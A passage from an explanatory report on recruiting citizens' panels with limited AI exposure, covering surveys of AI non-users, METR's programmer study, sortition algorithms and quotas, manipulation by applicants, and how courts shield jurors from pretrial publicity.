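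These gaps can easily be larger than what the logs record. Suppose a member spends five hours a day reading, watching and talking, and her logs cover two of them. If she scores 20% for those two hours, her score for the whole day could be anywhere between 8% and 68%. A short diary would narrow this range a little. For one week, organisers could message her at a few random times each day to ask what she is reading, watching or discussing and where it came from. They would learn how she divides the other three hours between television, social media and conversation, though nobody yet has good estimates of how much AI has shaped each of them.

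## Who abstains from AI, and who refuses to work without it

Organisers would have less to measure if they recruited only abstainers, who have no chatbot conversations to count. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of the 5,119 US adults in a February 2026 Pew survey never used chatbots. But these people are older and poorer than other Americans, and some avoid AI because of opinions that could also affect how they vote on a panel. By contrast, 24% of Americans use a chatbot every day, and some of them may refuse to join a panel that doesn't allow it.

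### What a panel of abstainers would look like

Age makes the largest difference. In Pew's survey, 34% of people under 30 never used chatbots, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those aged 65 and over. In lower-income families, 59% of people were non-users, compared with 34% in upper-income families. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots. So were Republicans and Democrats, which would make it harder to accuse organisers of partisan bias for recruiting non-users.

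In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, Ford and Ford (2026) analysed answers from 7,209 people to a US Census Bureau survey that asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the previous two months. The share who said yes rose from 42% among people with no college education to 80% among those with a graduate degree. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, they still found a gap of 26 percentage points.

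Their figures are detailed enough to estimate the makeup of a random group of 100 non-users. For example, 36.7% of adults have no college education, and 58.1% of that group reported no AI use. These non-users make up 21.3% of all adults, about half of the 42.9% who reported no use. About 50 of the 100 would therefore have no college education.

| Group | Among 100 American adults | Among 100 non-users |
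|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 19 | 14 |
| Aged 60 or over | 32 | 43 |
| No college education | 37 | 50 |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 34 | 20 |
| Household income under $25,000 | 19 | 26 |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | 19 | 11 |
| Women | 51 | 55 |

Quotas could restore the number of graduates to 34, but graduates who never use AI may still differ from other graduates in ways no quota covers.

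### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many people don't use AI range from about a fifth to two-thirds. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people in the European Union aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey, so 67% had not. Use ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. As in the United States, use was much lower among older people (7% of those aged 65 to 74) and people with little formal education (22%, compared with 49% of the highly educated).

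Spain's national statistics office, INE, found in its *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025) that 62.1% of respondents had not used generative AI in the previous three months. Later that year, the research foundation Funcas found that only 21% had never used any of the AI tools it asked about (*El uso frecuente de ChatGPT en España sube del 4% al 28%*, 2026). INE's figure for non-use had fallen to 45.2% in its *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026).

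| Survey | What people had to have done to count as users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Funcas, Spain, December 2025 | Used any of the listed AI tools, even once | 21% |
| Ford and Ford, United States | Lived in a household where someone had used AI in the past two months | 43% |
| INE, Spain, 2026 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 45% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, United States, February 2026 | Said that they "ever use" a chatbot | 51% |
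| INE, Spain, 2025 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 62% |
| Eurostat, European Union, 2025 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 67% |

Funcas counts someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2024 as a user, but INE does not. Funcas also surveyed people only online, while INE interviewed some by phone as well, so Funcas was less likely to reach people who avoid technology.

Question wording also affects who counts as a non-user. The European survey asked about using AI "to create content" such as text, images or code, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). A person who only asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg might reasonably answer no. Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" a chatbot in 2024 to "Do you ever use" one in 2026, so people who tried one and gave up can now answer no.

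Organisers who want members without carry-over from past AI use should therefore use the older wording, because with the newer one they could recruit someone who talked to a chatbot every day for a year and stopped last month.

### The reasons people give

Pew asked non-users to rate five possible reasons for not using chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% concern about their personal information, 76% distrust of the answers' accuracy and 55% not knowing how to use them. Only 14% worried that others would judge them. The percentages add up to 307, so the average non-user gave about three reasons. Fewer called each a major reason: 60% for lack of interest, 54% privacy, 45% accuracy and 29% not knowing how.

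The format of Eurostat's question probably explains much of why Europeans seem to care far less about privacy. Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason for not using AI, and 64% said they had no need for it, 14% didn't know how to use it, 9% didn't know it existed and only 7% named privacy or security. In INE's Spanish figures for 2025, where people could give several reasons, 67.1% said they had no need and 43.8% named privacy or security. Many people apparently worry about privacy but would not put it first.

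The Spanish figures also show how reasons vary with education. Among non-users who had not completed primary school, 59% said they didn't know how to use AI, compared with 33% of those with a doctorate. Doctorate holders were more likely to say they didn't need it (76%, compared with 56%).

Spain's 2026 figures on awareness of AI among non-users look wrong. Europa Press' *El 54,7% de los murcianos utiliza la IA generativa* (2026) reports that 56.9% of non-users said they didn't know such tools existed, up from 24.7% a year earlier. This would mean that the share of the population unaware of AI tools rose from about 15% to 26% while use was growing quickly. A survey by Fundación BBVA (2026) found that eight in ten Spanish adults had heard of chatbots, which leaves about 20% who could be unaware. According to OKdiario's *El 56,9 % de quienes no usan la inteligencia artificial en España* (2026),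 people under 45 gave this reason more often than older people did, which is also hard to believe.

One possible explanation is that INE began asking for a single main reason and that the "no need" label was put on the wrong row. The other two figures, 18% for not knowing how and 8.5% for privacy, are close to Eurostat's. This is a guess, but organisers shouldn't assume that half of Spain's abstainers have never heard of AI.

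Pew found that 67% of American non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% thought it very or extremely likely, and 12% weren't sure. People may be poor judges of their own future use. In Spain, the share of non-users fell by more than a quarter in one year. If the same happens elsewhere, organisers will have fewer abstainers to choose from each year, and those who remain will probably be increasingly unlike everyone else.

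### What abstainers might think about the future

None of these surveys asked non-users about claims in space, so any account of how they would vote is conjecture. It helps to consider their reasons for not using AI separately, though many have more than one.

People who aren't interested in AI are probably the largest group. Some are retired or do manual work and have little use for a chatbot. They have no obvious reason to favour or oppose waiting fifty years. But they might find asteroids just as uninteresting and decline the invitation, in which case organisers would recruit too few of them.

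People who don't know how to use AI tend to have less education, at least in Spain. They might be wary of a future that depends on technology they already find difficult, or they might want space industries to start soon in the hope that they will provide jobs for their children.

An employer's ban on AI reveals little about the employee's own opinions of it. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which employer restrictions were one of the main barriers for people who didn't use ChatGPT. But a bank clerk who can't use it at work may still use it at home. Workers who don't use it in either place would make unusually good members of an AI-free panel, although they might come from only a few occupations. Pew didn't offer an employer's ban as a reason for abstaining, so its survey can't show how common that reason is in the United States.

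Distrust could affect votes more directly. A woman who doesn't trust a technology company with her medical questions may not trust a mining company with an asteroid either, and she might vote to postpone claims. But many people who don't abstain from AI are distrustful too. Among all adults in Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

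Non-users who oppose AI on principle would cause the most trouble. Someone who avoids AI because she thinks technology is changing the world too fast would arrive at the panel with her answer to the question about waiting fifty years almost settled. Ford and Ford report that 32.4% of the non-users who gave a clear answer said they had actively opted out of AI. That is about 11% to 14% of all adults, depending on how one counts the people who weren't sure. It is a rough upper limit on how many people object on principle, because the survey didn't ask why they opted out, and some will have done so over privacy or accuracy.

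Among people who didn't use AI, education and income made no clear difference to whether they had opted out, although both are closely linked to whether people use AI. Women in this group were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, and people who sometimes worked from home were about 10 points more likely than those who didn't. So a panel of people who had opted out would look quite different from a panel of non-users in general.

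Pew's figures suggest that not all abstainers are pessimistic about technology. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Women use chatbots about as much as men but are more pessimistic (43%, compared with 36%). Low use and pessimism are more closely linked by income, since upper-income Americans use AI more and are less pessimistic than lower-income Americans. In every age group, between 61% and 65% say AI is advancing too quickly.

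These comparisons are between groups, and within each group non-users could still be more pessimistic than users. Before recruiting anyone, organisers could check this cheaply by asking a few hundred users and a few hundred abstainers to rate the postponement of space claims. If users and abstainers of the same age and education gave similar ratings, organisers would have less reason to worry about recruiting abstainers.

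### Abstainers still encounter AI

Even a panel of people who don't use chatbots would not be AI-free. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Because 51% of adults don't use chatbots, at least 11% must read the summaries without using a chatbot, even if everyone who said no or wasn't sure is a non-user. That 11% is about a fifth of all non-users, and the true share is probably higher because some chatbot users must not read the summaries.

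People aged 65 and over are much less likely than younger people to read these summaries. If organisers recruited only people who avoided both chatbots and summaries, the panel would probably be even older than one that excluded only chatbot users.

Some abstainers live with people who use AI. A retired man may never have opened a chatbot, but his wife might read its answers aloud to him or use it to plan their holidays. He would count as living in an AI-using household under the Census Bureau's question and as a non-user under Pew's. For the panel, he is somewhere in between, because he has heard a chatbot's answers but has never asked it anything himself.

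### Programmers who didn't want to give AI up

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had trouble getting programmers to work without AI. It had found in an early 2025 experiment that AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower. In August 2025 it began a larger one, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

The 57 programmers worked on their own open-source projects for $50 an hour. They described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. Across more than 800 tasks, METR compared how long tasks took with AI allowed and with it forbidden, hoping to measure how much time AI saved.

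METR randomly decided whether programmers could use AI on each task they submitted, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" if they had to do too much the old way, which they compared to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Other people declined to take part at all. Some participants were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks.

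An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If he holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining seven would take 70 hours without AI and 58 with it. METR would then estimate a saving of only 17%, even though it had randomly assigned every task it received.

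In the raw results, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the data is missing the people and tasks AI would help most. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, but it considers programmers' higher expectations of AI the main cause of the missing data.

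In February 2026 METR announced that it was changing the design of its experiment. It suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and giving everyone fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more programmers might decline to take part, and the experiment would be worse at detecting small effects. Studying records of ordinary work, asking programmers better survey questions or testing AI systems on their own would avoid the need for a group without AI.

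### Would panel members refuse too?

Panel members have less reason to refuse to work without AI than METR's programmers did. A programmer who spends 20 hours on a task that would take two with AI falls behind on a project he cares about. A panel member gives up the same four weekends whether or not she has an AI adviser, and most of her work is listening and talking. She is also less likely to depend on AI. In the United States, 4% of adults say they use chatbots almost constantly, and another 12% say they use them several times a day.

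The panel format also includes some of METR's proposed remedies. Everyone considers the same question over a fixed period, so nobody can swap it for an easier one. But members can still hold back effort. A member who misses her chatbot might let somebody else draft the group's recommendations, and organisers would still count her as a full participant because she attended every session.

Some members depend on AI. A member with dyslexia may rely on it to summarise long documents, and others need machine translation. They might refuse to work without it for practical reasons, and the panel would then lose people whose views it already has trouble hearing. A human reader or interpreter would let more of them take part.

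Refusals would change the panel's vote more if the people who left held very different views from those who stayed. Suppose 24 of the 100 people on the unassisted panel use AI daily, and 30% of them favour postponing space claims, compared with 43% of the other members. Only the 24 comes from Pew's survey. About 40% of the full panel would favour postponement at the start. This would rise to about 41% if half the daily users left when they learned the rule, and to only 43% if they all left. The effect on the discussion could be greater if the daily users were also the members with technical knowledge.

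Refusals do more damage if they affect only one of the two panels. Organisers can largely avoid this by asking people, before the lottery that divides them, to agree to join either panel. Anyone unwilling to work without AI would then be missing from both, so the comparison would remain fair. But the organisers would learn nothing about how an AI adviser affects the people who rely on AI most.

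## Choosing members by how much they use AI

Organisers can ask volunteers how much they use AI and use the answers when they draw the panel. They could recruit only abstainers, reserve extra seats for people who use AI little or not at all, or draw a cross-section of the public and ask its members to give up AI for a while. All three designs are harder to carry out because few people accept an invitation to join a panel, and those who do are not typical.

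### From invitations to a panel

To fill the 110 seats on Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households with about 60,000 eligible residents. Only 1,715 of them, or 2.9%, volunteered, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). Highly educated, older and urban people were more likely to volunteer. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, too few to fill the six or seven seats that people with that view would have held on a proportional panel.

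Organisers compensate with quotas, such as a rule that a panel of 40 must include between 19 and 21 women. But quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose organisers invite 30,000 people, 51% of whom never use chatbots, and 1% of these abstainers volunteer, compared with 3% of AI users (both rates are invented). The pool then contains 153 abstainers and 441 users. A simple lottery for 100 seats would choose about 26 abstainers. To choose 51, in line with their share of the people invited, organisers have to give each abstainer a one in three chance and each user a one in nine chance.

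These unequal chances are fair in one sense. An invited abstainer has a 1% chance of volunteering and then a one in three chance of a seat, which makes 1 in 300 overall. An invited user has a 3% chance and then one in nine, which is also 1 in 300. Flanigan and colleagues turned this into a general method. If q is a volunteer's probability of accepting an invitation, the method gives that person a chance of selection proportional to 1/q:

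chance of a seat = number of seats × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over all volunteers)

In the example, 1/q is 100 for an abstainer and 33.3 for a user, and the sum over the pool is 30,000. An abstainer's chance is therefore 100 × 100 / 30,000, or one in three.

Nobody knows q in practice, because organisers learn nothing about the people who throw the letter away. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the pool with 1,915 people from a general social survey. If a trait was more common in the pool than in the survey, people with that trait had probably been more willing to volunteer. To do the same for AI use, organisers would need a survey that asked about it in the same words they use with volunteers, and existing surveys put the share of non-users between about a fifth and two-thirds. The method also can't correct for traits that nobody asked about, such as anger about AI, even if they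 lead people to volunteer.

Real panels have quotas on several traits at once, which makes it hard to find even one panel that satisfies them all. Older software chose members one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to cause trouble with a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but some volunteers had almost no chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, published an algorithm called Leximin that raises the smallest chances as far as the quotas allow. It works as follows:

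1. Find a few panels that satisfy every quota.
2. Work out how often to choose each of these panels so that the least likely volunteer has the highest possible chance.
3. Look for another valid panel that would raise this lowest chance further, add it to the list and repeat step 2. Stop when no other panel would help.
4. Keep the lowest chance where it is, raise the second-lowest in the same way, and continue up the list.
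5. Choose one panel by lottery, using the probabilities from the earlier steps.

In tests on data from ten real panels, the older software gave some volunteers a chance close to zero in nine of them. With Leximin, the least likely volunteer had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had in an equal lottery. For the largest pool, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, compared with 6.4% in an equal lottery. Organisers can also hold the final lottery in public. The organisers of a panel in Michigan published a numbered list of 1,000 possible panels, so a volunteer who was on 47 of them could see that her chance was 4.7%.

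Leximin makes volunteers' chances of selection more equal, but it does not correct for the people who never replied. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, says that organisers use quotas "to supposedly compensate" for an unrepresentative pool. This scepticism seems justified for AI use, because the abstainers who volunteer could be unusually curious or worried.

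### AI use as a quota

A quota of 51 abstainers in 100 makes a panel more representative, since it corrects for abstainers' reluctance to volunteer. A quota of 75 would reduce the panel's AI exposure further but make it less representative. Organisers should decide whether they want a representative panel or lower exposure before they choose a quota.

Separate quotas for age and AI use don't guarantee that young abstainers get seats. Of every 100 American adults, about 20 are under 30, and about seven of those never use chatbots. But a panel of 100 could meet quotas of 20 young people and 51 abstainers with 20 young AI users and 51 older abstainers. Organisers can prevent this with a combined quota, such as six to eight abstainers under 30.

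Every extra quota leaves fewer valid panels to choose from. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) examined nine real sets of volunteers and quotas. In four of them, the quotas were so restrictive that at least one volunteer was certain to get a seat. If the pool contained only six abstainers under 30 and the quota required six, all six would be on every possible panel, whatever their views.

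Organisers could leave AI use out of the quotas and hope that the age and education quotas produce roughly the right mix. How well this works depends partly on the selection algorithm. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, removed one category of quota at a time from real selection problems and checked how often the resulting panels satisfied it anyway. Leximin did relatively badly because it draws from a short list of panels, and sometimes none of them had the right mix. Their own algorithm, which gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, satisfied the missing quotas more often. It could handle 78 of 86 real selection problems. But even this algorithm wouldn't reliably produce a panel with 51% abstainers from a pool with 26%.

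For a trial with an assisted and an unassisted panel, organisers also need to balance AI use between the two. If they select 200 people, including 102 abstainers, and split them by a simple lottery, one panel will have at least eight more abstainers than the other about a third of the time. Organisers can avoid this at no cost by holding separate lotteries for abstainers and users, with half of each group going to each panel.

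### Three ways to build the panel

A panel of people who have never used a chatbot would have no carry-over, only ambient exposure. But it would exclude about half the public, including most people under 50. If the assisted panel were an ordinary cross-section, any difference between the two panels could come from who was on them rather than from the adviser. Organisers could keep the comparison fair by filling both panels with non-users, but they would then be testing an AI adviser on people who have never wanted one.

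With 75 seats for abstainers and 25 for AI users, every large group could be represented, and the number of members with carry-over would fall from 49 to 25. The users would still pass on arguments from chatbots to the people they sat with. Organisers could compare how abstainers and users voted, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 23 percentage points, so they could detect only a very large gap. Even a gap that large might reflect the members' ages or attitudes rather than their use of AI.

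If all the members of a representative panel agree to give up AI for a period and stay, the panel keeps its mix of people. The break prevents new direct use and lets some of the carry-over fade. The main danger is that heavy users leave. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose members so that a panel is still representative and the right size after last-minute dropouts. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) considers how to choose replacements. Organisers who wanted 24 daily users and expected a quarter of them to leave could start with 32. But the daily users who stayed would probably depend on AI less than the ones who left, and quotas can't correct for that.

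The choice between these designs depends on two unknown quantities. Let c be the number of points by which AI has moved the average user's rating of postponement. Let d be how much higher abstainers would rate postponement than users would if nobody had ever used AI. If a is the share of abstainers on the panel, the panel's average differs from the public's AI-free average by

error = (a − 0.51) × d + (1 − a) × c

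The first term is the error from having too many abstainers, and the second is the influence of AI on the other members. The formula treats abstainers as unaffected by AI and ignores any influence between members. The table gives the error in points on the 0 to 10 scale for two invented cases, assuming that half of AI's influence fades during the period without AI.

| Panel | AI has moved users by 1 point, abstainers differ by 0.5 | AI has moved users by 0.5 points, abstainers differ by 1 |
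|---|---|---|
| Abstainers only | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 75 abstainers and 25 users | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Representative, no period without AI | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Representative, all members give up AI | 0.25 | 0.12 |

An abstainer panel has a smaller error than an ordinary representative panel only if AI has shifted users' views by more than they would have differed from abstainers' views without AI. The mixed panel is a compromise between the two, and if both errors push the average in the same direction, it is never more accurate than the better of those two panels. If the errors push in opposite directions, some mix would cancel them out, but organisers cannot know which mix.

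A survey of users and abstainers wouldn't settle the matter, because it can measure only d − c. If the two groups gave identical ratings, c and d might both be 0 or both be 1. If both were 1, a panel of abstainers would be as wrong as an ordinary representative panel.

For now, a representative panel whose members give up AI seems the best default. The longest follow-up of AI persuasion found that a single conversation produced a lasting shift of only about 0.2 points on this scale. Abstainers also clearly differ from users in age, education and their reasons for avoiding AI. A panel of abstainers would be easier to justify if researchers found that years of daily use shift opinions by a point or more.

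### Reweighting the votes of abstainers

Organisers who choose a panel of abstainers could still correct its votes for age. They would multiply each person's vote by a weight, which is the age group's share of the public divided by its share of the panel. The table uses the rates of non-use that Gottfried and colleagues report for each age group and the approximate share of American adults in each group.

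| Age | Share of adults | Never use chatbots | Expected number among 100 abstainers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 20% | 34% | 13.3 | 1.51 |
| 30 to 49 | 33% | 39% | 25.1 | 1.32 |
| 50 to 64 | 24% | 58% | 27.1 | 0.88 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 77% | 34.5 | 0.67 |

For example, adults under 30 are 20% of the public, and 34% of them are non-users, so non-users under 30 make up 6.8% of all adults. All non-users together make up 51.3%, so 13.3% of non-users are under 30. For them to represent 20% of the public, each of their votes has to count as 20/13.3, or about 1.51 votes.

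Weighting makes a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on some people than on others. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights here add up to 100, and their squares add up to about 110, so the effective sample size is 10,000/110, or about 91. Correcting for age therefore increases the margin of error on a vote only slightly, from 9.8 to 10.3 percentage points.

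Correcting for education shrinks the effective sample slightly more. On Ford and Ford's figures, weighting for education alone would reduce the effective sample size of 100 abstainers to 88. If age and education were unrelated among abstainers, weighting for both would reduce it to about 80.

Weights don't correct for attitudes that affect both AI use and opinions about space. If 50% of abstainers and 35% of users in every age group favoured postponement, and the figure for the whole public were 43%, the abstainer panel would come out at 50% both before and after weighting. Weighting for age could make the error larger. Most people under 30 use chatbots, so a young person who has never done so may be more likely than a pensioner to have avoided them on principle. The weights would then give the most influence to the members whose abstention is most closely linked to their opinions. This is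 a guess, since Gottfried and colleagues' account of non-users doesn't report reasons by age.

Weighting also fails when a group has almost no abstainers. Suppose 5% of adults are under 35 and work with computers all day, and only one in twenty of them has never used AI. On average, a panel of 100 abstainers would include half a person from this group, and about three panels in five would include nobody from it, leaving no one whose vote could be weighted. If the panel included one such person, their vote would have to count as five, so if they changed their mind, the result would move by five percentage points. The effective sample size would still be about 86, too high to reveal this problem.

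Even perfect weights could not correct the discussion the panel had already had. In a representative panel of 100 with 20 people under 30, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including nobody that young. With 13 people under 30, the chance is 23%. Organisers can count a young woman's vote as one and a half after the discussion, but that doesn't add a young person to the groups that had none. If nobody in a group asks who will be alive when the fifty years are up, its older members will vote without having considered the question, and weighting can't show how they would have voted if they had.

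Many panels also end by agreeing on a text, which organisers can't reweight. And members may reasonably object to a rule that gives a student more than twice as much influence as a pensioner.

### Lying about AI use to get a seat

If AI use affects the lottery, some volunteers may lie about it. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a ten-person climate policy panel that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance of a seat by telling the truth. If one of them claims to be less concerned, he competes with four others for two seats, and his chance rises to 40%. No algorithm can remove this incentive while keeping the panel representative, because people in scarce groups must have better chances.

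Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually claim to belong to a group with few volunteers, and usually lie about something that is hard to check. They tend to act alone. AI use is tempting to lie about because there is no way to prove that someone has never used a chatbot, even though a chat history can show that they have.

In the earlier pool of 153 abstainers and 441 users, an honest user has an 11% chance of a seat, while a user who claims to abstain has a 33% chance. If 5% of the users lie, 22 of them join the abstainers, and about six of the 51 abstainer seats go to people who use AI. A panel of only abstainers would be worse, because users who told the truth would have no chance of a seat and the same 22 liars would take about 13 of the 100 seats. Someone who lied about using AI to get onto the panel may also be more likely than other members to use it secretly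 once there.

Recruiting more volunteers reduces the reward for lying, but it lowers the number of seats liars take only if the smaller reward persuades some of them to be honest. With ten times as many invitations, the chance of selection for the mixed panel would be 3.3% for an abstainer and 1.1% for a user, so a user would gain only about two percentage points by lying. But if 5% of users lied, they would still take about six seats.

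The choice of algorithm matters too. Flanigan and colleagues proved that with Leximin, one person can sometimes guarantee himself a seat by lying, however large the pool is. In a version of their example, a panel of 100 must include exactly 50 abstainers and exactly 50 people who oppose postponing claims in space. The pool contains 60 abstainers who favour postponement, 60 AI users who oppose it and 280 AI users who favour it.

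The only way to satisfy both quotas is to take 50 people from each of the groups of 60. Adding an AI user who favours postponement would require an abstainer who opposes it, and the pool has none, so the 280 AI users who favour postponement have no chance of being selected. If one of them pretends to be an abstainer who opposes postponement, each panel that includes him has room for one of the other 279. Leximin raises the lowest selection chances first, so it includes him on every panel it might select.

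Baharav and Flanigan designed an algorithm called Goldilocks to avoid both very low and very high chances. It looks for the lottery with the smallest value of

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

On seven of the nine real datasets, Goldilocks kept both the highest and lowest chances of selection within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve. If the pool grows a hundredfold and the share of liars stays the same, the limit on what a liar can gain falls to about a tenth of its earlier value with Goldilocks, but may not fall at all with Leximin. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that their algorithm also resists manipulation about as well as any algorithm can.

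These guarantees assume that the pool contains plenty of people of every type, and they don't help in the example of the 280. Goldilocks would also always select the liar, and the algorithm by de Azevedo and Gölz would select him more than 99.9% of the time, because almost every valid panel includes him. Organisers can best protect themselves by avoiding exact quotas on answers they can't check, and by recruiting enough volunteers that no combination of answers gives anyone such a high chance of selection.

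Organisers can also make it harder for applicants to guess which answer to give. The registration form could ask about AI among a dozen other habits, such as watching television and using public transport, and organisers could publish the quotas only after registration closes. An invitation that advertises a panel without AI would show applicants which answer to give and would probably attract people who dislike AI.

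Organisers could instead ignore AI use in the lottery and ask about it only after choosing the panel, when nobody can gain a seat by lying. In the invented pool, this would produce about 26 abstainers and 74 users. Weighting the abstainers up to 51% would reduce the effective sample to about 75 people, a larger loss than the correction for age causes. The discussion would also include only about 26 abstainers, but organisers could be more confident that they had told the truth.

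## What courts have learned about shielding jurors

Courts also choose ordinary people by lot, and they have long experience of controlling what those people hear. Jurors must decide a case on the evidence presented in court. The traditional threat to this is pretrial publicity, meaning news coverage and other public discussion of a case before trial. American courts have five main ways to deal with it. From mildest to most severe, they can tell jurors to avoid outside information, question people before putting them on the jury, postpone the trial, move it elsewhere, or sequester the jurors, which means housing them together, away from news and other people.

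### From a warning to a guarded hotel

Instructions cost almost nothing, so judges give them in ordinary trials as well as famous ones. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), written for US federal courts, are unusually thorough. Under these instructions, the judge tells jurors before the trial not to research the case or discuss it with anyone, including their families. The judge repeats this at the end of each day, and the next morning asks whether anyone has learned or shared anything about the case outside the courtroom, "even if it was accidental". Jurors can raise a hand or talk to a member of staff in private at the next break.

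The same instructions warn jurors that they may see pop-ups or targeted advertisements about the case through no fault of their own. A juror who sees one should ignore it and tell the judge. This is about as close as courts come to dealing with ambient exposure, and jurors are probably more willing to report it because nobody blames them.

Instructions are much less reliable at removing what a juror already knows. According to *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read about a case, and many judges believe they can restore such jurors to neutrality, but both are typically wrong. In *Trial by Tabloid*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022) tested an educational video about implicit bias. Some participants read publicity about a murder case an average of nine days before watching the trial. These participants were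 more likely to convict, and the video did not change this.

The evidence on more general prejudices is slightly more encouraging. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* cites a combined analysis of 34 studies of racial bias among mock jurors, people who play jurors in experiments. The bias was small overall but larger in studies that gave participants no judicial instructions. The studies also differed in other ways, so the instructions may not have been the reason.

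Voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors, lets a court exclude people who have followed a case closely. The judge or the lawyers ask each person what they have heard and whether they can set it aside. The first question is fairly easy to answer, but the second requires people to judge their own bias, and someone who has been influenced without noticing will sincerely say yes.

A postponement gives jurors time to forget. The persuasion experiments discussed earlier suggest that a shift in opinion has a half-life of between about 3.5 and 15 weeks. A six-month postponement would leave less than 1% of the shift with the shorter half-life and about 30% with the longer one. But the defendant may be in jail during the delay, and witnesses' memories also fade.

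Moving a trial works if the coverage is mostly local, but courts rarely do it, even when the defendant could be sentenced to death. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a 2018 study of such cases by Shirin Bakhshay and Craig Haney, who found that the coverage tended to be highly negative and sensational.

Sequestering jurors for a whole trial is even rarer, though some judges do it for the deliberations alone. A comment in the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), which cover federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, cites a 1947 decision that described letting jurors go home each day after a warning as the "usual practice".

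In 2013 a Florida court sequestered the jury in the trial of George Zimmerman, who was acquitted of murdering Trayvon Martin. The local sheriff's office put the cost at about $33,000 for 22 nights, or $1,500 a night for six jurors and a few alternates. The personal burden can be much greater. The jurors in O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial lived in a hotel for almost nine months, and the court dismissed ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates for various reasons.

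Sequestration can stop new coverage from reaching jurors, but its effect on their verdicts is hard to measure. Judges order it mainly in notorious trials, which differ from ordinary ones in the crime, the lawyers and the length. If sequestered juries convicted more often, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test would sequester juries at random, which few courts would agree to do.

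### How much publicity affects verdicts

The Jury Expert (2014), a magazine about trial research, says that people who read negative publicity about a defendant are generally more likely to convict. Its main source is a 1999 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Nancy Steblay and three colleagues. It covered 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between negative publicity and judgements of guilt. If half of all jurors would convict, that correlation means about 58% of jurors exposed to the publicity would convict, compared with 42% of the others.

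In a larger meta-analysis of 98 effects, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, coverage hostile to the defendant was associated with stronger perceptions of guilt, and favourable coverage with weaker ones. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, what the control group had read, and whether the researchers studied individual jurors or whole juries.

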